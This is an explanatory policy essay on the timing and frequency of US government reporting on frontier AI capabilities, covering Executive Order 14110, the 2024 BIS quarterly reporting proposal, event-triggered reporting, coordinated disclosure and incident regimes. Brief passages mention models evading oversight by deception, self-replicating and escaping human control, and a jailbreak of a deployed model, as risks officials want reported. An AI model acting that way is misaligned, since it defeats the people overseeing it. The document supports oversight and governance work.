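# Timing and frequency of government reporting on frontier AI capabilities

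## What governments want to know about frontier AI and how they find out

Government reporting on frontier AI refers to the ways public officials learn what frontier models can do. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this spring may be ordinary a year later. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds a risk criterion, defining frontier models as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The best-known ones come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which is why much of the debate about reporting has concerned US policy.

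A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. President Biden made this a formal category for AI in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines a *dual-use foundation model* as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

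A model meets this definition even if the company releases it with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Officials therefore want to know what the model could do without those safeguards, and ordinary customers never see that. Nobody can know it before testing the model, so the order used the amount of training computation as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could set better conditions. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

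### The abilities that concern security officials

Finding and exploiting software flaws is the clearest case of dual use. A programming mistake can let an intruder into a system, and an exploit is the code that takes advantage of it. A model that finds such mistakes quickly helps both the software's maker to fix them and an attacker to exploit them, so it matters a great deal who finds them first. Biden's order gave the example of automatically finding and exploiting flaws across a wide range of targets.

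Governments also worry that models could help people develop or use chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are more concerned about people without the training than about states that already employ weapons scientists. The order's test was whether a model substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use such weapons.

Governments also want to know whether a model could act outside human control. The order named models that evade oversight by deception and asked companies for any test results on self-replication, meaning a system's ability to copy itself onto other machines.

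The order's examples do not include speeding up AI research. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) centres on this ability in a hypothetical emergency, where one generation of models makes a company's research two to three times faster and the next makes it ten times faster. Under pressure from competitors, the company then lets the system run much of the research by itself. The figures are invented for a planning exercise. The same concern appears in the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026. Its list of reportable matters includes evidence that a model can autonomously speed the development of more powerful systems, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Faster research also affects reporting itself, because it leaves less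 time between one new capability and the next.

Governments ask about more than the dangers of frontier AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that drafted a reporting rule in 2024, wanted to know how many US companies were building frontier models, whether the models were reliable enough for military equipment, and how well the companies protected them against cyberattack (Federal Register, 2024). These questions have little to do with misuse and reflect the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS relied on, which concerns industry's readiness to support national defence. BIS also wanted to prepare for foreign adversaries or non-state groups using the models to develop weapons.

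### Why the developer usually knows first

A company trains a model on computers it controls, tests it, often has its own staff use it, and only then offers it to customers. Outsiders first get access at that last step. In the scenario Wasil and colleagues describe, the whole emergency happens inside the company, where employees are worried but don't know whom in government to call.

Kolt and colleagues describe an inherent information gap between government and industry. They contrast AI with aviation, where regulators can make sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and finance, where regulators have privileged access to new products. AI regulators have had nothing comparable and have often been caught unawares. For example, early drafts of the European Union's AI Act left out foundation models.

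Outsiders sometimes find problems that the developer has missed or considers less serious. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's Fable 5 model (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the jailbreak was too narrow to justify withdrawing the model, but the government, acting on Amazon's warning, disagreed.

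### What a government can do with early knowledge

Knowing about a capability early is useful only if someone can act on it. With software flaws, the action is fairly clear. Officials can report the flaws to the people who maintain the software, get patches out, and give hospitals, banks and utilities a head start over attackers. President Trump's June 2026 order directed agencies to form a clearinghouse for this work.

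Officials can also brief defenders about a weakness that no single patch will fix. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in the first days of December 2026 the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. That same week the White House repeated its assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The two statements are more consistent than they first appear. Replacing cryptography across many systems is slow, so a warning is most useful while the threat is still some way off.

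Restricting access is a harsher remedy, and in June 2026 the US administration used it both after and before general release. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when both were already in use. Anthropic could not block only foreign users in real time, so it withdrew the models from the public everywhere. A legal technology firm sued over the harm to its Canadian developers, and the Commerce Department fully lifted the controls on 30 June. The White House intervened before the general release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family and had the company limit the models to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI's chief executive and others complained, but the restriction did not take the models away from people whose work already depended on them.

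Finally, a government can change its defence plans. BIS expected test results to help it judge whether the country needed new investment to counter a dangerous capability, or better protection against theft of the models. Wasil and colleagues recommend written plans for particular emergencies, with agreed "triggers" that put the plans into effect and regular drills to test them. These preparations take longer than a patch, so they need the longest warning.

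### Four routes by which information arrives

A *periodic report* is due on fixed dates, regardless of what has happened. The standard example is the 2024 BIS proposal, which would have required developers to report to the agency every quarter.

An *event-triggered report* is due within a set time after a defined event. Moran's bill would give developers seven days from the discovery of dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department. They could file an incomplete first report and add to it as they learned more.

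In *pre-release testing*, government evaluators examine a model before its developer releases it. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had been working with it since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Every major US frontier developer had then joined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By that time CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can examine the underlying ability that Biden's definition was meant to capture.

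The last route is for the government to study models that are already available, including foreign ones. CAISI's agreements provide for assessment after release as well as before it, and are also meant to give the government a clear view of international AI competition. Once a foreign model is on the market or free to download, the government can study it even if the developer isn't required to report to Washington and has signed no testing agreement. The drawback is that the government gets access no earlier than everyone else.

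The four routes differ in what determines their timing. Periodic reports follow the calendar, while event-triggered reports follow a discovery by the developer. Pre-release testing depends on the company's release plans, so it may miss a model that the company uses only internally. In the fourth case, the government can start at any time after the release.

Some proposals don't fit neatly into one of the four routes. Wasil and colleagues want regular interviews with company employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that three House members put forward at the start of December 2026, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external use. Inspectors based at a company would not have to wait for a report. Jassy's warning about Fable 5 did not come through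 any of the four routes.

### Two flows called reporting

"Reporting" covers both what companies tell governments and what governments tell legislatures and the public. Under Biden's order, companies had to inform the Commerce Department about their models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security had to report to the President on how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Moran's bill gives a developer seven days to tell Commerce, which then has 48 hours to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs of the most serious matters.

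A government can be good at collecting information about frontier AI but bad at informing the public. The Bureau of Industry and Security promised to keep companies' submissions confidential, because a description of a dangerous capability is itself worth stealing. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic made no provision for public transparency. The administration finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* the following month.

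Congress has begun to look for its own sources of information. More than two dozen House members have joined a new caucus that plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why an AI system malfunctioned or how it was compromised (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When companies are slow to report to agencies, the agencies' own reports are delayed too, because an agency cannot pass on within 48 hours what no company has told it.

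### US policy in outline

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require information from developers of dual-use foundation models "on an ongoing basis". The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required such reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction on which the proposed rule rested. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

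Since then the White House has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page Accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Days later the President set up an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier safety laws. By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, none of which had become law.

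### The question and where the answers divide

The question, then, is when and how often developers should tell governments what their models can do, and whether reports on a fixed calendar can keep up with capabilities that arrive unevenly and sometimes without warning. People who have thought about it disagree on four points:

1. How predictable capabilities are. Steady growth would suit a calendar. Emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and appear unforeseen in larger ones, would not.
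2. How long the delays last, counted from the developer's discovery to the moment the government has information it can use, and whether the harm is likely to come sooner.
3. Whether developers notice what their models can do, and whether they tell the government promptly when they do notice.
4. Whether governments have the staff, the security and the legal powers to use what they receive.

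## The case for reports on a fixed calendar

How much a government learns from reports on a fixed calendar depends on the details, which BIS set out in full in its proposed rule of 11 September 2024. BIS already had regulations for surveying the defence industry, but under them no company had to report anything until the bureau sent it a survey (Winston & Strawn, *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports*, 2024). The surveys were usually one-off studies of a single industry, and BIS had done one on artificial intelligence in 1994 (Bullock, *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, 2024). The new rule would have made reporting automatic and continuous.

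### Who would have had to report

The duty applied to "covered U.S. persons", defined in the Federal Register as US citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organisation set up under US law, including its foreign branches. A university or research centre could count as a company. The duty began only with one of two activities, so almost none of them would have had anything to report.

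The first was a training run that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. BIS defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Models trained mainly on biological data have a much lower threshold, and BIS left them to a separate survey.

The second was acquiring, building or otherwise coming to possess a very large computing cluster, meaning a set of machines linked to work on one job. The links had to carry more than 300 gigabits per second, and the cluster's theoretical top speed had to exceed 10^20 operations per second. Biden's order had set the networking figure at 100 gigabits, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) points out, so BIS was proposing to cover fewer clusters. A cluster running at the threshold speed would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall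 short of the theoretical maximum, but anyone who owned such a cluster could still train a model that crossed the first threshold.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. All or virtually all models then in use had been trained with less computation than the training threshold, so BIS was mostly asking about the next generation of models.

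### Four dates and three clocks

A company with something to report would have emailed BIS by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. Each notice would have had to list the activities planned for the following six months, so the April notice would have covered plans up to 15 October. Egan, Simon and colleagues, in *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty*, read the requirement as also covering the quarter just ended. Because a notice was due every three months and covered the next six, a training run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it started.

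The notice was only an opening. BIS would then have sent questions on four subjects:

- training activities, and how the company protected them against attack
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run a copy), and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous uses
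- anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security

The list was a minimum, and BIS could add to it. The deadlines were as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of activities | Company | By the quarterly date |
| First questions | BIS | No limit |
| Answers | Company | 30 calendar days |
| Finding that a filing is incomplete | BIS | No limit |
| Corrected filing | Company | 14 calendar days, repeated until complete |
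| Answers to clarifying questions | Company | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |

All three deadlines applied to the company. BIS set itself no deadline for sending questions or for noticing that an answer was incomplete, so the exchange could have been quick or slow depending on the bureau.

A company that had filed a notice but had no further reportable activity had to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters. After a single notice on 15 April 2025, for example, the affirmations would have continued until 15 January 2027. Once it had sent all seven, the company did not have to file again until it planned another large run or cluster.

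### What became of the proposal

The rule never took effect. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and later that month Bullock expected BIS to adopt an amended version unless the next administration scrapped it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Three days later he signed a new one, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy.

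BIS issued no final rule and may never have formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes it as proposed and not enacted. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*, a law firm's summary of the Commerce Department's 2025 agenda, does not include it among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. This omission is weak evidence because the summary covers only rules that affect international trade.

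The revocation left in place the legal power to collect reports, which came from the Defense Production Act and an older executive order that delegates the act's survey powers to the Commerce Department. Critics, including the libertarian Americans for Prosperity Foundation, argued that the act is for emergencies and defence production. Bullock thought the act's wording was broad enough to allow continuous reporting, and no court had to decide. As of August 2026, most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill extending them by five years.

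President Trump's order of June 2026 did not restore the reporting duty. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* explains that the order does not require developers to submit any model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes federal AI governance as "executive and voluntary", with the binding rules coming from the states and from industry-specific regulation.

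### What regularity buys

BIS said a fixed schedule would help companies plan and so make reporting easier. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, unintentionally strengthened this argument when it listed the people a report would involve, including the staff who run the computing infrastructure, those who build, evaluate and attack the models, the business teams who forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers who support them all. These groups can agree on one document much more easily when they have known the date for a year. They also don't have to argue about whether something is serious enough to report, because the report is due anyway.

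A fixed calendar also makes a missing report informative. If a company owes a report only when it discovers something, officials can't tell from its silence whether it found nothing, failed to look, or found something and kept quiet. But if a developer that filed in April sends nothing by the 15 July deadline, an official can call the next day without needing to suspect anything. A written affirmation of no activity is better still, because the company makes it under a rule that, Bullock notes, carried potential civil and criminal penalties.

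BIS would have gained only part of this advantage. A company that had never filed a notice owed no affirmations, so its silence could mean that it was below the thresholds or ignoring the rule. The cluster requirement would have helped BIS tell which, because a large run needs a large cluster. If someone else owned the cluster, that owner had to report it separately, and BIS could have asked who was using it.

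The affirmation also left a gap, because the regulation's text had the company affirm only that it had no large training run or cluster to report. Suppose a developer finishes a run in March and plans no other, and in September its testers find that the model can write working exploits. On 15 October the developer could truthfully affirm that it had no "applicable activities". In its explanation of the rule, BIS described a broader affirmation, that nothing in the company's last report had changed, and a new test result would presumably count as a change. BIS never finalised the rule, so it never had to reconcile the two versions. The largest developers are probably training or planning something in most quarters, so they could seldom have affirmed that they had nothing to report, but a smaller company with one big model could have done so for almost two years.

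A third benefit is comparison. An official can learn little from one report about a model's skill at finding software flaws, but can see from four in a row whether the skill is growing and how fast. Common dates would also have let BIS compare several developers at the same moment. Bullock expected the government to learn, by collecting such reports, which information it needed and what the information meant.

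The proposal made comparison harder than necessary because companies that had answered the January 2024 survey needed to report only additions and changes. An official would have had to piece together the current picture from several filings. In its *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for a cumulative overview in each quarterly report, which would have solved this but added some repetition.

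Comparison also requires companies to measure the same things in the same way. Two technology trade associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), asked for a consistent method of counting training computation, and both pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. SIIA also wanted BIS to revise its questions as the technology changed, because current benchmarks are imperfect and companies can game them. Such revision is sensible, but it makes new answers harder to compare with old ones. BIS could have kept a few questions constant and changed the rest.

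### The look-ahead and its limits

A company can report a discovery about a model only after the model exists. The six-month look-ahead would have given BIS notice of a large training run while the company could still change how it conducted the run. The first topic of the bureau's questions was the security of the training process, and the best time to ask about that is before there are weights to steal. Government testers would also have had time to prepare.

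The warning depended on the company having planned the run by the quarterly date. If it decided in late April to start a run in June, BIS would not have heard about it until July. Runs of this size need so much hardware that last-minute decisions are probably rare, but a company that already owned the cluster could start one at short notice.

Even a punctual notice would not have told BIS what the trained model would be able to do, because there would not yet be a model to test. The company would know roughly how much computation it meant to use and when, and it might have a forecast of the result, but it would have no test results. BIS would have learned that a run above 10^26 operations was coming, but not whether the resulting model would help someone write exploits or make a pathogen.

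The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* criticised the reliance on computation more generally. The think tank argued that a model that uses a lot of computation may pose little threat, while a better-designed model that uses less may be more dangerous and escape the rule. It wanted thresholds based on performance. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find the most dangerous existing models. But a performance threshold is useless for looking ahead, because nobody can measure the performance of an untrained model. Planned computation is a crude measure, but it is available before training.

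Companies would have reported actual findings later, in their answers to BIS's questions about red-teaming. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project (2025)* notes that even while Biden's order was in force, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. BIS's proposal likewise asked for the results of relevant tests without requiring particular ones, so a company that had not tested for some ability would have had no result to report. BIS could have asked about that ability specifically, but it is not clear that its power to ask questions would have let it require tests. The calendar could also do little about a sudden finding between two reporting dates, which is why IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* called for ad hoc reports as well.

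### Every quarter, twice a year or once

BIS invited comments on the reporting interval. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported quarterly notices so that the government could see whether companies were testing models for safety before releasing them and whether innovation was meeting military needs. Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions, according to Bullock. CCIA and SIIA each proposed a semi-annual or annual schedule, and CCIA also wanted to double the time for answering follow-up questions to 60 days. The Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reports.

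Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented objected to mandatory reporting itself. OpenAI's requests concerned the content and use of the reports, and it wanted BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. The disagreement about the calendar was therefore fairly narrow.

Neither BIS nor CCIA offered much evidence about AI. CCIA complained that BIS had not justified such frequent reports, and BIS had indeed said little more than that a quarterly schedule would provide "timely information" while letting companies plan. But CCIA also asserted that semi-annual or annual reports would be frequent enough to capture developments, without discussing how fast those developments were coming. Its other argument was about the government's capacity, since it thought BIS would struggle to review so much material every three months.

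The trade groups also overlooked how a longer interval would affect the look-ahead. With quarterly notices, each six-month window overlaps the next by three months. Semi-annual notices would still cover the whole year, but each plan would appear only once, and a plan made after one notice could go unreported for up to six months. Annual notices would leave half the year uncovered. If the notice were due every 15 April, a run planned for November would first appear the following April, when it might already be over. Closing that gap would require a look-ahead of at least a year, which none of the three groups proposed, although companies' plans are less reliable that far out.

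BIS could have addressed some of the groups' complaints more simply than by requiring fewer reports. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company had to keep describing a cluster it had already reported, and CCIA suggested a short confirmation that the cluster was still operating. BIS had already promised that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, so it could have accepted CCIA's suggestion and kept the quarterly dates.

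SIIA's concern about start-ups is hard to reconcile with the thresholds. In 2024 a company needed vast computing power to cross either one, and a start-up that could afford a run of 10^26 operations would not have been a small business in the ordinary sense. BIS also expected to raise the thresholds as the technology advanced.

### How heavy was the burden?

BIS estimated that its survey would take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. If 15 companies qualified, the most BIS expected, the survey would take each one about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, which is roughly two weeks of full-time work for one person.

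BIS's estimate implies an average of at least 333 hours per company, because the average would rise if fewer than 15 companies qualified. With five companies, the same total gives 1,000 hours each. The Chamber treated 333 hours as the maximum that BIS expected any company to spend. CCIA correctly called the figure an average but, like the Chamber, assumed that all 15 companies would qualify.

All three groups said the estimate was too low, but none offered a number of its own. CCIA said that it "vastly underestimates" the work, and SIIA said that quarterly reporting would be "considerably more time-intensive". The Chamber said it had surveyed its members and come to the same conclusion. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, called compliance costs minimal next to the cost of building large models or running the clusters, but it also gave no estimate in hours. Bullock went further and described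 the duty as little more than sending "an e-mail or two" every few months, which fits the notice but not the answers to BIS's questions.

Nobody supplied a better estimate, and BIS did not explain how it had reached its own. Some companies must have had relevant experience, because the January 2024 survey had asked questions similar to those BIS now proposed to ask regularly. Any company that answered could have worked out how many hours it took, and the Chamber could have collected those figures when it surveyed its members. The groups may well have been right that BIS's number was too low, since describing a model's security and test results involves many departments, but they gave BIS no basis for correcting it.

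Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each of 15 companies would need about 3,300 hours a year, which is less than two full-time employees. That is a small expense for firms able to train models on this scale. The Chamber stressed that the reports would take the time of many technical experts, and the more serious problem is that some of them would be the same people who test the models for dangerous abilities.

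Annual reports would save less of that time than they seem to. A company that reports once a year still has to describe a year's worth of training runs, test results and security changes, and has to reconstruct some of them months later. The savings come mainly from fewer rounds of coordination and legal review. A short form for unchanged information would save much of the same work without making the government wait a year.

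## The case for reports within days of a discovery

While the trade groups were asking BIS for fewer reports, four non-profits asked that companies keep filing every quarter and also report certain developments between filings. The four were the Future of Life Institute, Palisade Research, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

In the Future of Life Institute's comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, Chaudhry (2024) called progress in dual-use models "uneven and unpredictable" and warned that developments important to national defence could happen within days. MIRI (2024) explained that such speed might come from improvements to finished models. A large training run often takes months, but a developer can improve a finished model much faster by fine-tuning it, prompting it differently or connecting it to other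 software. Rapid progress also makes it hard for a company to predict what it will be doing in six months, which weakens the look-ahead in the BIS rule.

The four groups mostly wanted a *capability trigger*, which is met when a developer finds that a model has a certain capability, before any harm occurs. An *incident trigger* is met when something has gone wrong, such as a theft of model weights or a loss of control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most official definitions of an AI incident, including the one in the EU's AI Act, depend on harm that has already occurred. Under such a definition, a model that can break into a power company's computers is reportable only after someone has used it to do so.

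### Four definitions of a reportable discovery

Chaudhry asked that companies report any "unforeseen system behaviors" within one week of discovering them. The comment defines these as dual-use capabilities that nobody would reasonably expect from the activities the company had planned for the next six months. The company would also have to flag them in its next quarterly report.

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, wanted companies to have a five-day deadline for reporting any major capability improvement with imminent implications for national defence, whether or not they had expected it.

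MIRI asked for prompt reports of significant unforeseen developments and of departures from the plans a company had given BIS. Under its proposal, for example, a company that decided mid-quarter to train a model above the reporting threshold would have to tell BIS within about one business week. Such a report can arrive before the model has any capabilities to discover, because it concerns the decision to train. MIRI thought ad hoc reports might also discourage companies from starting risky runs just after filing a quarterly report.

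IAPS described its target more loosely, as "spur-of-the-moment or rapid breakthroughs" that quarterly reports might miss. Its summary sets no deadline for the extra reports and could mean that BIS would have to request them. If so, BIS would first have to learn of the breakthrough some other way.

### The same finding under each definition

Suppose a developer files its notice on 15 April 2025, describing a training run meant to produce a better general-purpose model. On 2 June, with the run nearly over, the developer's engineers decide on an unplanned change to its last stage. On 10 June a tester sees the new version find a serious flaw in widely used software. This might be a fluke, so the team repeats the test, and by 20 June it is sure the model regularly finds such flaws. Nobody outside the company has used the model, which the company plans to release in September.

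| Proposal | Must the company report the finding? | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS rule alone | Yes, when BIS asks for test results | BIS's questions after the July notice | 14 August, if BIS asks on 15 July |
| Chaudhry | Yes, if the ability was not reasonably foreseeable | Discovery | 17 or 27 June |
| Palisade Research | Yes, if the improvement is major and its implications are imminent | Not stated, presumably discovery | 15 or 25 June |
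| MIRI | Yes, if it is significant and unanticipated | Not stated, presumably discovery | 17 or 27 June |
| IAPS | Probably, as a rapid breakthrough | Not stated | None stated |
| Incident trigger based on harm | No | Harm | None until harm occurs |

In three of the proposals, it is unclear whether a company discovers a capability when it first sees it or when it is sure of it, so each has two possible deadlines. If the deadline is counted from when the company is sure, the company can delay it by continuing to test. It would be better to count from the first credible result and accept an incomplete report, as Moran's bill does.

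The surprise test has a larger weakness. The company could argue that a better general-purpose model was bound to be better at finding flaws, so the result was foreseeable and could wait for the next quarter. Palisade's wording avoids that problem, but the company could then say that nothing is imminent until September. That would be a poor argument, because someone could steal the model in June, but the word "imminent" allows it. A trigger covering any capability that was either unexpected or serious would catch the finding more reliably than either proposal alone.

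MIRI's rule about changed plans could produce the earliest report. If the decision of 2 June counted as a departure from the stated plan, the company would have to report it by 9 June, the day before anyone saw the model find a flaw. BIS would learn about the change but not its effect. However, developers adjust their training methods constantly, and if every adjustment counted, BIS would receive many reports of trivial changes.

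MIRI also suggested making the reporting interval proportional to the typical length of a large training run. It considered quarterly notices generally appropriate and anything less frequent than twice a year insufficient. But if quarterly reports suit three-month runs, for example, six-week runs would call for a report every six weeks. BIS would have to track how long runs take and how accurately companies predict their own plans.

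If training runs become longer, the rule would make reports rarer, even if developers were improving finished models faster than ever. MIRI's six-month limit would limit this effect. MIRI also expected that training length might stop being the right measure once AI contributed substantially to AI research, or once models gained much of their ability from extra computation while answering. In the hypothetical case, a shorter reporting interval would have helped only by luck, because the important change took a few days.

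### From the finder to the defenders

A prompt report is of little use if it sits in an inbox at BIS. The most detailed plan for what should happen next is *coordinated disclosure* of dual-use capabilities, which FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* recommended to Congress. FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation. It illustrated the process with a case much like the one above:

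1. A *finder* discovers the capability. In the example, a company's staff notice during development that a model can find and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems by itself. Finders can also be government evaluators, hired testers or independent researchers.
2. The finder reports it to a *coordinator*, a government clearing house that collects such reports. FAS wanted BIS to do this job.
3. The coordinator carries out triage, which means judging how serious each report is and deciding who should have it. It sends this one to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads on cyber threats to infrastructure.
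4. The *defenders*, here CISA and its partners, check the claim and respond. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in some older systems, and then arranges for the developer and infrastructure companies to use it regularly to find flaws that need patching.

Other working groups would handle chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, manipulation, and loss of control. The most severe cases, those threatening hundreds or thousands of deaths, would go to the President and the National Security Council.

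FAS modelled the scheme on the way security researchers disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds one tells the software's maker or a coordinating body in private, and delays publication while the maker prepares a fix. FAS borrowed the private channel, the intermediary and the head start for defenders. It also proposed an AI version of the system that CISA uses to decide which software flaws need attention first.

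*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a reason why that head start matters more as AI improves. Defenders have to build and test a patch, while attackers only have to build an exploit. Suppose that attackers need ten days, and defenders need the same ten plus another ten for testing that AI cannot shorten. If a model cuts the first ten days to one, attackers need one day instead of ten, while defenders need 11 instead of 20. Giving both sides the same model at the same time therefore favours the attackers.

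The comparison with software is weaker when it comes to fixing the problem and then publicising it. Software usually has one maker, who can fix a flaw in it. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but another company may train one with the same ability a few months later. The lasting remedy is to repair a very large number of other people's systems, so the capability may never be safe to publicise.

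FAS would also have companies leave the model's architecture, training data, and training and fine-tuning techniques out of their reports, because these details are commercially sensitive and worth stealing. That is sensible, but in the invented case CISA would learn what the model can do without learning which late change made it possible, so it could not tell whether other developers were about to make the same change. The coordinator could partly make up for this by asking those developers to test their models for the same ability.

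FAS compared its system to a fire alarm. The system is better at catching sudden jumps in capability than slow growth, so a model that improves a little every month might never trigger it. FAS expected the government to eventually need more continuous monitoring to catch gradual improvement.

Two years later, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) applied the same three roles to models that companies use only internally, which are often the most capable versions and the least regulated. It proposed starting with a voluntary pilot because neither BIS nor CAISI had the authority to require AI incident reports.

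### What reactors, aircraft and laboratories report

Other dangerous industries already report much sooner than a quarterly schedule would require. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, drew on the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research. Ortega argued that the worst accidents in each of these fields could kill thousands of people within months, and that advanced AI might soon belong in the same category.

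Safety rules in other industries require reports of warning signs as well as disasters. In 2024 a nuclear operator notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a containment system at one of its plants had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours after an organism escapes containment, and airlines must report an accident immediately. These reports allow officials to investigate and change the rules. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led to a research programme and, in 1980, to new fire safety rules for plants.

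Ortega's version for AI would require a company to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that document, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours of discovering it. If the company had claimed that the model could not help an amateur attack the electricity grid, and then caught an amateur using it that way, it would have to report the event even if the attack failed.

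The proposal covers only publicly released systems, so it would not have required a report in June about the unreleased model described above. The company would have had to address the finding when it wrote its case for the September release. Ortega notes that companies could in principle write such cases for systems used internally too. This would be a considerable improvement for a government that wants early warning.

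Similar worst cases are a good reason for similar urgency, but the same kind of reporting criteria may not work. Engineers can specify in advance what a containment system must do and then check whether it does. But skill at finding software flaws is a matter of degree, and test results depend on how hard the testers try. The national security case is a clever response because it makes companies set their criteria beforehand. However, Ortega doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, and companies and officials would probably disagree about that.

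### Vague triggers

A company would have to judge what counts as "major", "imminent" or "unforeseen", and it could be punished for judging wrongly. According to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting*, breaking the BIS rule could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Even *The Closing Window* (2026), which calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, concedes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that their results are hard to translate into a level of risk.

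*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* discusses "tripwire capabilities", which developers or governments list in advance and which trigger a response when a model shows them. It recommends setting the threshold for reporting well below the point at which the risk becomes unacceptable. This margin makes the exact wording less important, because a company that reports slightly too early doesn't have to stop work.

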